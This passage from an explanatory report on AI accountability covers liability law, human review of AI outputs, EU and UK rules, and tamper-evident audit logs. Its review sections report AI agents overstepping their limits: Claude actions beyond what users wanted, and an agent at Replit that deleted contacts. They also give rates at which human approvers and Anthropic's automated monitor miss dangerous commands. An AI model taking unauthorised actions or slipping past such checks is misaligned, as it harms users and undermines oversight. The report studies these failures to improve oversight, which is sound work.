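The lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* is about that division of liability. Workday supplies software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the company for discrimination in 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he alleges that he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies using the software and was rejected every time.

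Workday replied that it was only a software vendor, not an employer or an employer's agent, according to Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, cites three federal discrimination laws that define "employer" to include an employer's agents. In July 2024 the court allowed the claim that Workday was such an agent to continue, but dismissed the claims that it was an employment agency and that it had discriminated intentionally. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that employers had plausibly delegated to Workday their traditional role of rejecting and advancing candidates. The court relied heavily on how much the software decided automatically, which suggests that a provider's legal exposure grows as its product makes more of the decision.

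In May 2025 the court preliminarily allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action. According to HR Dive, Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from practices that unintentionally disadvantage older people, and cited two federal appeals courts that had taken that view.

On 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled on claims against Workday under California employment law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, report that Workday wanted its liability to depend on whether its customers were liable. Lin rejected this and, following a 2023 California Supreme Court decision, held that a business acting for an employer is directly liable for its own part in regulated activities. Although the plaintiffs live in various places, they had adequately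 alleged that Workday designed and ran the screening from its California headquarters. She dismissed one plaintiff's new race claim and a new theory about Workday's own hiring because the plaintiffs had no permission to add them.

No ruling has yet found that the software discriminated, and the June decision only lets the plaintiffs try to prove it. Its reasoning still fits the economic argument well. Workday can compare results across many employers and change the software, which a single employer can't do. An employer can decide how much weight to give a score and whether to reconsider a rejected applicant. If only the employer had to pay, Workday would have less reason to look for bias that no individual customer could see.

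### How contracts and insurance move the loss

A court may hold the provider liable, but a contract can move the cost to the deployer through an indemnity, a promise to cover the provider's losses. Tim Sanders, an executive at the software marketplace G2, told IT Brew in *Who's accountable when there's an AI disaster?* that a vendor may ask for protection from liability in its contracts and that customers should negotiate. The economics support his advice, though he is not a lawyer and his company helps businesses choose software.

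Suppose the payments office's contract limits the provider's liability to one year's fees, or 30,000. The provider won't buy the 50,000 safeguard, even if a court would have made it pay the full 200,000 without that limit. If the office also agrees to indemnify the provider against claims by suppliers, the provider pays none of those claims. The office then pays for errors in a model it can't inspect or change, and its only remedy is to spend 120,000 on reviewers.

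Harris doesn't need to make the provider pay for everything. If one of her staff enters the wrong bank details, the office could have prevented that loss more cheaply than anyone else. For faults inside the model, she should ask for a liability limit well above the cost of fixing them, no requirement that her office indemnify the provider for its own defects, and a duty on the provider to tell her promptly about faults that other customers find. A small office may have too little bargaining power to get any of this. If so, it should count the uncovered losses as part of the price.

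Some indemnities protect the deployer, but customers can easily overestimate how much they cover. In September 2023, Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers of its Copilot products against copyright claims over the products' output, on certain conditions. That kind of promise does not cover an output that is wrong but doesn't infringe copyright. Under the EU Product Liability Directive, a contract can't reduce what a manufacturer owes an injured person, but businesses can agree among themselves who finally pays.

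Insurers have started to exclude AI losses from ordinary policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for some professional and management policies, covering claims that arise from any actual or alleged use of AI. A deployer can therefore sign an indemnity expecting its insurer to pay, then discover that its policy excludes the claim. The deployer then bears the loss, though it can neither fix the model, as the provider could have, nor demand a fix, as the insurer could have.

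Full insurance can weaken prevention as well. If the insurer covers all 200,000 and charges the same premium with or without the safeguard, the provider has no financial reason to buy the safeguard. A premium reduction of more than 50,000 would give it one. In 2025, through a company called Armilla, insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering cover for losses when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. Such cover gives the insurer a reason to test the system before selling the policy, but the market is new, and insurers have little claims experience from which to set premiums.

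### Whether liability discourages useful systems

A provider that has to pay for every error might withdraw a system that does more good than harm. Suppose the payments system prevents 500,000 of fraud against the office, causes 200,000 of harm to suppliers and earns a fee of 100,000 that barely covers its costs. At that fee, the provider would go out of business if it were liable for all the harm. But it could buy the 50,000 safeguard and raise the fee to 150,000, and the office would still be far better off than without the system. Raising the fee works when the people who benefit also pay, but it works less well for a free medical chatbot, whose users may benefit greatly but give the provider no income to cover its mistakes.

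The evidence from other industries is mixed. In a 1993 study of American manufacturers, Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that companies facing low or moderate liability costs did more product research as those costs rose, but very high costs reduced it. American production of light aircraft fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to fewer than 1,000 in 1994, and manufacturers blamed lawsuits, although fuel prices and a large stock of used aircraft probably contributed.

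Congress then ended most claims against the manufacturers of light aircraft more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012) found that the chance of an accident fell by about 14% once an aircraft passed that age, apparently because owners and pilots flew less at night and took more precautions. This result counts against putting every loss on the manufacturer and fits Calabresi's principle, since a pilot can prevent some accidents more cheaply than the company that built the aircraft decades earlier.

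The British refund scheme has not clearly driven useful services away so far. Most payment firms absorbed the cost, but three had more noticeable cost increases, and one firm's extra refunds equalled 2.6% of its revenue. Britain's share of global investment in financial technology fell from about 12% before 2023 to 7–8% since 2024. Frontier Economics found no evidence that the refund rule was responsible and pointed to interest rates and wider market conditions. One year is too short to rule out a slower effect on new firms.

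Liability might also discourage disclosure, because a provider that records a fault creates evidence for the next claimant. This risk is greater where claimants must prove carelessness than under strict liability. A record that the provider knew of a fault can prove carelessness and decide the case, so managers may prefer not to know. Under strict liability, the provider owes compensation whether or not it was careless, and finding the fault early reduces the number of people it has to pay. But it may still hope that victims never connect their losses to the product. The EU's disclosure rule helps only people who already have enough evidence for a plausible claim, which excludes a supplier who doesn't know that software put its invoice on hold.

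## Setting up human review that catches errors

A supplier who doesn't know that software put an invoice on hold can't complain, so the supplier depends on a reviewer to notice the mistake. One large test of whether people notice such mistakes comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. It involved Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software, runs commands on a user's computer, and can ask the user to approve each command first.

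Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study with 1,053 testers hired through a research vendor. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, although approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

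In ordinary use, people rejected 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts and 39% of the plans it presented before starting work. Neither figure measures how often people catch errors, because even a careful user would approve nearly all commands, most of which are harmless, and a user may reject a safe plan because they want a different feature. The gap still suggests people think harder about a plan than about its individual steps.

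Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It published the study while announcing that an automated check would replace most approval prompts, and poor performance by human reviewers makes that change look better. The setting was also artificial. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, which may have made them careless, although knowing they were being evaluated may have had the opposite effect. Testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been fast clickers from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approval requests don't lead to safe behaviour, but notes that the automated check missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that the check withstands deliberate attacks.

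### Why reviewers miss errors

Reviewers miss errors partly because errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% of the images did. Errors are just as rare in the payments office, where 1% of the recommendations are wrong.

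In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. Each participant saw ten tables, each with one figure to accept or flag as wrong. The researchers had written the figures themselves so that they could control the errors. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

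Participants caught 82% of figures with altered digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required applying the reporting rules, even though the rules were on every screen. A reviewer in the payments office may likewise spot a mistyped amount but miss an invoice that breaks a contract term.

The experiment also tested whether the effort of correcting an error discourages people from reporting it. Half the participants had to type the right figure whenever they flagged one as wrong. Beck and colleagues found that this group flagged fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones, but also rejected fewer correct ones. Accuracy was 68% in this group and 66% in the other, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. Because the extra work led people to accept more errors, an office that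 loses far more from a wrong payment than from a short delay should let a reviewer object with one click and have somebody else work out the right amount.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. This is a correlation, and the experiment gives managers little guidance on how to make reviewers more sceptical. Participants who saw three wrong figures at the start were no more careful afterwards than those who saw three correct ones. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference either, though it was small and most participants could expect not to win it.

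### How long use can weaken a reviewer

The fall from 17% to 5% happened within single sessions, and a night's sleep might reverse it. Mitchell and colleagues worry about a slower decline. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because a person who leaves the work to an AI agent gets less practice in the skills needed to check it. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. Operators of an automated plant intervene only when something unusual happens, which is when they need the most skill, but automation gives them little chance to maintain it.

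Mitchell and colleagues add that the decline could reinforce itself. Developers often treat people's approvals as evidence that a system works well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, a developer who trains on those approvals may produce a system whose plans are confident, brief and easy to skim. The next users will then check them even less.

Their position paper relies on other people's studies, many of them about chatbots rather than agents. The best direct evidence for lost skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the doctors began using AI to help find growths in the bowel. The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.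 The researchers did not assign patients or periods at random, so something else may have changed as well.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions in the user's name, often several in a row, which are much harder to keep track of. Their reply explains why adapting would be slow but doesn't show that people can't adapt, and nobody has followed the same reviewers of AI agents for long enough to find out.

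### Reviewing fewer requests for longer

The five reviewers in the payments office each work six hours a day, so they have 1.8 minutes for each of the 1,000 requests. Ten of the recommendations are wrong. At the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's study, the reviewers find about 1.4 of them.

Suppose the office instead picks out the 200 requests most likely to be wrong, such as large invoices and those with new bank details. Each reviewer now has 40 requests a day and nine minutes for each. If the 200 contain eight of the ten errors and the reviewers catch 60% of those, they find 4.8 errors a day in the same working time.

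The 13.6% is a borrowed rate from a different kind of work. The eight errors and the 60% are assumptions. Here is the number of errors found each day under other assumptions, to compare with the 1.4 from reviewing everything:

| Errors among the 200 selected requests | Reviewers catch 13.6% | Reviewers catch 30% | Reviewers catch 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (no better than chance) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
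| 5 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 4.8 |

With eight errors among the selected requests, the new arrangement is better than the old one if reviewers catch more than 17% of those errors. If the extra time doesn't change the share they catch, the new arrangement is slightly worse.

The extra time may or may not help. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, time spent had almost no simple correlation with accuracy. Once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics, slower participants caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Errors would be more common among the selected requests (4% instead of 1%), which should also help, judging by Wolfe's results. But giving reviewers nine minutes without any additional information would probably not raise the catch rate to 60%.

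Reviewing every request also introduces errors, because reviewers sometimes reverse correct recommendations. If they reverse 2% of the 990 correct ones, they create about 20 new errors a day, twice as many as the system made. If they review only the selected requests, which include 192 correct recommendations, the same rate produces about four.

Reviewers should also check a random sample of the other 800 requests. The rule that selects the 200 is based on someone's idea of what an error looks like, so reviewers who see only those 200 will miss any new kind of error that doesn't fit that idea. A claimant who works out the rule can also write a request that it won't select.

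The office could give 20 of the 200 places to random requests. If errors are spread evenly among the selected requests, reviewers would then find about 4.4 errors a day instead of 4.8. On most days the random requests will contain no errors. But suppose a new kind of false invoice adds 20 errors a day outside the selected group. Reviewers who catch 60% of the errors they see would find one about every three days in the random requests, and none without them. Random requests also keep reviewers in practice on ordinary cases. The selection rule is itself an automated output, so it needs an owner who is told what errors reviewers find in the random requests.

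### Changing what the reviewer sees

A reviewer who reads the AI's advice to pay an invoice before opening it starts with an answer in mind. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own decision before seeing the AI's. Two experiments by Ujué Agudo and colleagues (2024), reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, support this. Participants judged defendants with advice from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy, particularly when they received it before making their own judgement.

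The other experiment, reported in *To Trust or to Think* (Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, 2021), tested three designs that made 199 participants think before relying on an AI recommendation. One design asked them to decide before seeing the recommendation. Together, the three designs reduced overreliance on the AI more than explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. Reviewers may therefore resist deciding first, which also takes time. The payments office could use this step for the 200 selected requests and send any disagreement between reviewer and system to a second person.

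A reviewer also needs evidence that is independent of the system's own account. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested this with coding agents. Most automated approvers read the text of a command and judge whether it looks safe. Wu and colleagues first ran each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, then gave the approver a short report of what had happened, such as which files had changed. Harm resulted in 6.7% of tasks, compared with at least 14.8% under six existing systems. Giving the approver a prediction of the command's effects also reduced harm, but only the observed effects also reduced the number of safe commands it blocked.

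The approver in those tests was an AI model, so they show the value of the information but not how well a tired person would use it. The length of the report matters for people too. Wu and colleagues cut the full record of one command from 165 kilobytes to 3.4. In the payments office, the equivalent is one screen with the invoice, the purchase order, the delivery note and the bank details on file. An explanation written by the system is a poor substitute, since it can be wrong in the same way as the recommendation. Reviewers also need training in the rules they apply, because the 31% catch rate for rule-based errors shows that evidence on the screen isn't enough.

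The evidence for reviewing whole plans is weaker. The 39% rejection rate shows that people engage with plans, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend grouping related actions so that a reviewer can judge them together. They also cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan. That assumption is risky, as the deleted contacts at Replit showed. A reviewer could approve a plan to clear old requests, then check the list of requests before the agent closes them.

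Software can do some of the checking before a person sees a request. A program can check that an invoice adds up, that nobody has already paid it and that the account number matches the supplier's file, and it will do this as well on the thousandth request as on the first. It can't tell whether the supplier did the work properly. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reports on a study in which maintainers of well-known open-source projects judged 296 pieces of AI-written code without knowing where they came from. The share they would have accepted was 24.2 percentage points lower than the share that passed automated tests. Part of that gap reflects how strict the maintainers were, since they accepted only 68% of human-written code that had passed all the tests. Still, a request that passes the software's checks needs a person to review it.

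### Time and power to refuse

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. Like Sterz and colleagues, they think reviewers need enough understanding and control to act. They also think the time available matters.

Time is the easiest of these to check. If Harris, the head of payments, expects each reviewer to finish 200 requests in six hours, a reviewer who spends 20 minutes on a suspicious one has to rush ten others. Her target should count hours of review, not completed requests. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks and moving people between tasks, including doing the same work without AI. They take these measures from earlier research and have not tested them on reviewers of AI agents. The drop in Anthropic's study suggests that breaks are sensible, but it doesn't show how long they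 should be.

Power to refuse means that a reviewer can stop a payment at once, without a manager's agreement. Refusing shouldn't take more justification than approving, so Harris could ask for one line of reasoning for either decision on the selected requests. Nobody with a target for fast payments should be a reviewer.

Reviewers can't see some errors in a single request, however much time they have. If the system wrongly holds one in ten invoices from new suppliers, each hold may look like reasonable caution. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish overseeing outputs as they happen from overseeing the system over days or weeks, with different people and different information. Novak, who receives the complaints about holds, is better placed to notice this pattern than any of the reviewers. The office has to measure how well a given team catches errors, because none of the published rates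 comes from the office's own work.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses claims for public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do so must be able to:

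- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

For some systems that identify people from biometric data, the EU AI Act requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

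These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026. Under the amended *Article 113*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. An office that only pays suppliers' invoices would probably fall outside the high-risk list.

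Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A provider could give reviewers all five abilities the article lists, and they could still approve 200 requests a day without reading them. Article 26 is more relevant because it requires deployers to give reviewers the necessary support, which a reviewer with 1.8 minutes per request arguably lacks, but the Act doesn't say how much time is enough.

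Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on an individual. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them or the individual explicitly consents. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In the *SCHUFA* case in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. Having a person sign off afterwards may therefore not exempt the decision from Article 22.

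Britain changed its version of the rule with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. Since February 2026, organisations have been free to make most significant decisions automatically, but they must tell the people affected and let them respond, contest the decision and get a person to intervene. Stricter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

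Both laws protect individuals, so they cover suppliers who are sole traders but not limited companies. For sole traders, the plan to review only 200 requests creates a legal problem, because no person takes part in the other 800 decisions. Reviewing all 1,000 at 1.8 minutes each might not count as meaningful involvement either. The office could send every "hold" on an individual's invoice to a reviewer and let software handle more of the "pay" recommendations, since a wrong "pay" doesn't deprive any supplier of anything.

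### Replacing routine approval with an automated check

In auto mode, Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code, a separate AI model examines actions before they run and blocks those it judges dangerous. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. By November 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

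When Anthropic ran the check on the same 1,053 dangerous commands, it blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5%, so keeping human approval alongside the check would have added little. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts switched off, and for those users the check doesn't replace any human review.

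Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the check. This is weaker evidence than the controlled study, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

The check does worse when it is unclear what the user has allowed. In an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested the check in April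 on requests that deliberately left the target or the risk vague, and it missed 81% of the unsafe actions. They attribute the difference to the kind of request and do not claim that their result contradicts Anthropic's figure. Anthropic has changed the check since then, but people at work often give vague instructions, such as "Clear the backlog".

The August study also compared the check with people clicking through dozens of prompts, which is a low standard. Nobody has compared it with a reviewer who has nine minutes, the source documents and the power to refuse. Anthropic wrote in the earlier post that the check was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The evidence supports using software for frequent, low-stakes approvals and saving people's attention for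 actions that could be harmful or hard to undo. Reviewers would then see only unusual cases, which could worsen the loss of skill that Mitchell and colleagues describe, so they would need regular practice on ordinary ones.

Somebody still has to answer for what the check misses. A user who no longer sees a prompt can't fairly be blamed for approving it, which removes one moral crumple zone, but the responsibility doesn't automatically pass to anyone else. Part of it belongs to the provider, which decides how strict the check is. Anthropic's first filter alone missed 6.6% of the 52 real actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding a second stage cut the wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. Accepting more misses for fewer interruptions may well be reasonable, but a customer who simply keeps the default setting accepts that tradeoff without considering it.

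The deployer is responsible for where it relies on the check. If the payments office used one, the check would need its own row in the table of owners, and the column for who sees its errors would be the hardest to fill in. A wrong block interrupts somebody's work, so people will report it, but a dangerous action the check allows looks the same as a safe one. Doyle might find a wrong payment weeks later when he reconciles the accounts. To find such errors sooner, Harris would have to give a reviewer time each week to read a random sample of what the check let through.

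## Keeping an audit trail that can be trusted

Doyle may not find a wrong payment until several weeks after it was made, and by then the reviewer may not remember approving it. Doyle needs an audit trail, a record that lets a third party reconstruct what a system and its reviewers did. The trail also has to convince people who have reason to distrust the office, as the subpostmasters had reason to distrust Horizon's records.

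### What one record must hold

Suppose Doyle notices that the office paid Ashdown Joinery 912 for an order worth only 412. The names and figures are invented. The record of that payment could look like this:

| What the record holds | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | Record 1, 4 May, 10:42 |
| Input | Invoice 2217 from Ashdown Joinery for 912, with a stored copy |
| System version | Model 4.2, instructions edited on 28 April |
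| Tools used | Bank-details lookup (matched); purchase-order search (no reply) |
| Output | "Pay" |
| Authority | Payments agent 3, acting for Harris; may recommend payments up to 5,000 but not release money |
| What the reviewer saw | The invoice and the word "pay", for 48 seconds; no warning about the failed search; purchase order available but not opened |
| What the reviewer did | Osei approved under her own login and typed "Amount matches the order" |
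| Effect | Bank transfer of 912 at 11:05, with the bank's reference number |

With this record, someone who has never met Osei can work out what went wrong. The purchase-order search failed, the software recommended payment anyway, and the screen showed Osei no warning. She also claimed to have made a comparison that she hadn't. If the record held only the invoice, the model version and the two approvals, Harris would probably blame Osei and leave the faulty search in place.

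*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many logs are too thin. They typically cover inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors, but many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to do what, or from how people carried out their oversight. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), similarly says that an organisation chart doesn't prove oversight. Proof requires a named reviewer with the power to decide, defined triggers for intervention, an escalation route, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

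The record also has to preserve Ashdown's file and the system's instructions as they stood on 4 May. If somebody has since changed either, running the invoice through today's system could give a different answer and hide the cause.

### Connecting an action to a person

The entry for Osei is useful only if nobody else can approve payments under her login. If all five reviewers share an account, the record shows only that one of them approved the invoice. The reviewer who approved it can deny doing so, which is called repudiation, and the other four can't prove that they didn't.

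AI agents often create the same problem. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) draws on interviews with ten people who work on AI governance in large organisations. Agents there usually ran under the accounts of the employees who created them, with all of those employees' access rights. One interviewee, who worked in healthcare, pointed out that a colleague without access to patients' records could read them through an agent built by somebody who had access. The log would then record the agent's creator as the person who read the files. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and ten interviews can't show how common the practice is. But any office can easily check for it by looking at which accounts its agents use.

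A delegated credential avoids this by giving the agent an identity of its own and stating whose authority it is using. It works as follows:

1. Harris logs in as herself and authorises payments agent 3 to do a particular job.
2. The login system issues a digital credential that names both Harris and the agent, lists what the agent may do and gives an expiry date.
3. The agent presents the credential with every action. The payment software refuses anything outside the list and copies the credential's number into the record.
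4. If the agent passes part of the job to a second agent, the second one gets a narrower credential that also names the first.
5. Harris can cancel the credential at any time, which stops both agents.

OAuth, the technology behind many "log in with" buttons, has had a standard way to name both a person and the software acting for them since 2020, so organisations don't have to invent one. The record should also include the permissions that were active at the time, as Elsayed and Jones's interviewees asked, so that an investigator can tell whether the agent had more access than the job required.

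A credential shows that Harris gave the agent its authority, but not that she approved this payment or could have foreseen it. It also doesn't show whether a thief has taken over the agent, though the limits in step 2 at least restrict what a thief could do.

### Showing that nobody has changed the record

A log in an ordinary database is only as trustworthy as the people who can edit it. A tamper-evident log is designed to reveal later changes or deletions, though it may not prevent them. It relies on a hash, a short value that software calculates from data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing even one character gives a different one.

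A toy hash shows the principle. It adds the previous record's hash to the payment amount, multiplies the sum by 37 and keeps the last three digits. The first record has no predecessor, so it uses 0 as the previous hash.

| Record | Amount | Previous hash, stored in the record | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 912 | 000 | 912 × 37 = 33,744 | 744 |
| 2 | 1,265 | 744 | (1,265 + 744) × 37 = 74,333 | 333 |
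| 3 | 93 | 333 | (93 + 333) × 37 = 15,762 | 762 |

This is a hash chain, because each record contains the hash of the one before it. Suppose somebody hides the overpayment by changing 912 to 412 in record 1. The hash of that record becomes 244, since 412 × 37 = 15,244. But record 2 still contains 744, so anyone who recalculates the chain sees the mismatch.

The toy hash is easy to defeat, since an amount of 1,912 also gives 744. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which computes a 32-byte hash from the whole record. Nobody has publicly reported two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

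Even a perfect hash doesn't stop somebody who controls the whole chain. After changing record 1, they can put its new hash, 244, into record 2, which gives record 2 a hash of 833. They then put 833 into record 3, whose hash becomes 262. Every record now matches the one before it, and a computer can rebuild a chain of a million records this way in seconds. The only evidence left is that the chain used to end in 762 and now ends in 262.

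The office therefore has to give the latest hash to somebody who can't be persuaded to change it, such as its external auditor. From 1995, the company Surety printed a hash of its customers' records in the New York Times every week, so a forger would have had to replace the copies of the newspaper held in libraries. Anyone who controls the log can still alter records made since the last hash was handed over, so longer gaps leave more records exposed. The hash also proves only that something has changed, so the office needs a copy that the same person couldn't edit to find out what the record used to contain.

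### Proving one record without showing the others

A chain is awkward for a supplier who wants proof about a single invoice, because the office would have to supply data for every later record to connect record 1 to the latest hash. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter.

For a log of four records, the software hashes each record, then hashes the first two results together and the last two together. It hashes these two joint hashes into one value, called the root, which the office lodges. To prove that record 3 was in the log, the office gives the supplier record 3, the hash of record 4, and the joint hash of records 1 and 2. The supplier can calculate the root from these and compare it with the lodged one without seeing anybody else's invoice.

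Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof, so proving one record among 1,048,576 (2²⁰) takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. With a chain, proving the first record could take a hash for each of the 1,048,575 later ones, or about 34 megabytes. At 1,000 records a day, the payments office would need nearly three years to produce 1,048,576 records.

The proof shows only that a record is in the log, so an official can hide a payment by never logging it. As a partial remedy, the office can number the requests and send each supplier the number when the invoice arrives. If the request is never logged, the supplier will hold a number that matches no record. The office could also lodge one root with its auditor and show a different one to a supplier, so the auditor and supplier should be able to compare roots.

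### Audita and the division of responsibility

With most logs, people still have to argue about which of several actions caused the harm. Audita, a system Du and Chen proposed for fleets of machines, combines a tamper-evident record with a method for calculating who was responsible.

Every command is a message that lists its author, its content, the earlier messages it responds to and its intended effect. The author signs it with a secret key, and anybody can check the signature with the matching public key, so even the person who runs the log can't forge someone else's message. At regular intervals, Audita puts the messages into a Merkle tree and chains the tree's root to the previous one. The vendor, the operator, the insurer and the regulator all hold the same root.

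After an accident, the software first discards commands whose intended effect never contributed to the outcome. It then grades the responsibility of whoever sent the others. The grade is

1/(*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different before this command alone decided the outcome. Du and Chen took this measure from earlier work by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern.

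Suppose two agents each order the payment to Ashdown, and either order is enough to release the money. Removing one order changes nothing, because the other still goes through. Each order would be decisive only if the other were removed, so *k* is 1 and the grade is 1/2 for both. Judging each order only by whether the harm would have happened without it would clear both agents.

The result changes if the payment software needs both orders. Cancelling either one would have stopped the payment, so *k* is 0 for each, and both agents get a grade of 1. The grades don't have to add up to 1, so a court couldn't use them as shares of the damages. If the second agent lacked permission and its order could never have worked, its grade is 0 and the first agent's is 1.

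Audita also compares each party's conduct with duties written down in advance. It classifies a party that caused harm without breaking any duty as involved but not culpable. When Du and Chen kept the facts the same and changed only the duties, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. Somebody still has to decide each party's duties, and that choice may matter more than the cryptography.

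The researchers tested Audita in two settings. In the first, several language models worked together on school maths problems, and the researchers measured how far each method's grades were from the correct ones. Audita had an error of 0.159 without seeing the answers to the problems. The best competing method had an error of 0.223, and a language model that read the log and named a culprit had an error of 0.589. With the smallest model tested, however, the best competing method was more accurate than Audita.

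The second setting was a simulated facility, with situations based on 42 public records of robot accidents. Audita graded every type of case correctly. In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, it assigned no blame, while the language models always blamed somebody, even though their instructions allowed them to answer "none". Du and Chen also forged entries in the record. The forgeries made an innocent party look guilty in all 450 trials when the record was an unsigned copy, but had no effect when it was signed.

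The perfect score shows only that Audita applies its definition of responsibility properly, because the correct answers followed the same definition. It does not show that the definition is fair. On 184 existing logs that nobody could rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the responsible agent 40.8% of the time, slightly less often than language models reading the same logs.

Audita's guarantees also depend on three assumptions, and an ordinary office would struggle with all of them:

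- Investigators can rerun the system exactly. A company that rents its AI model over the internet usually can't, and then gets only a statistical estimate.
- All influence between the parties passes through the record. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination elsewhere, some responsibility became invisible, although the software still didn't blame anyone wrongly. In the payments office, a phone call from Harris to Osei would have the same effect.
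- Nobody steals a signing key. A thief with Osei's key can sign as Osei.

The published tests of the system did not involve physical robots or working businesses. The signed, sealed record is the part an office could adopt now, because signatures and Merkle trees are established technology.

### A genuine record of a false statement

Osei's statement that the amount matched the order is false, but her record could pass every check described so far. She signed it, nobody altered it, and the auditor holds the right hash. Tamper evidence proves who wrote something and that it hasn't changed since. If Fujitsu had sealed Horizon's accounts perfectly, it would have preserved the false shortfalls.

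An investigator can expose a false statement by comparing it with something its author didn't write. Here, the record of which pages Osei opened contradicts her stated reason, and the purchase order contradicts the amount. Likewise, the bank's reference number is better evidence of payment than the agent's message that it has paid.

The same caution applies to an agent's explanation of its own reasoning. One person Elsayed and Jones interviewed called such explanations a "gold-mine" for finding faults. They can suggest where to look, but they were written by the same agent that made the mistake. The audit trail should record them as the agent's statements, separate from the surrounding software's log of the tools the agent used.

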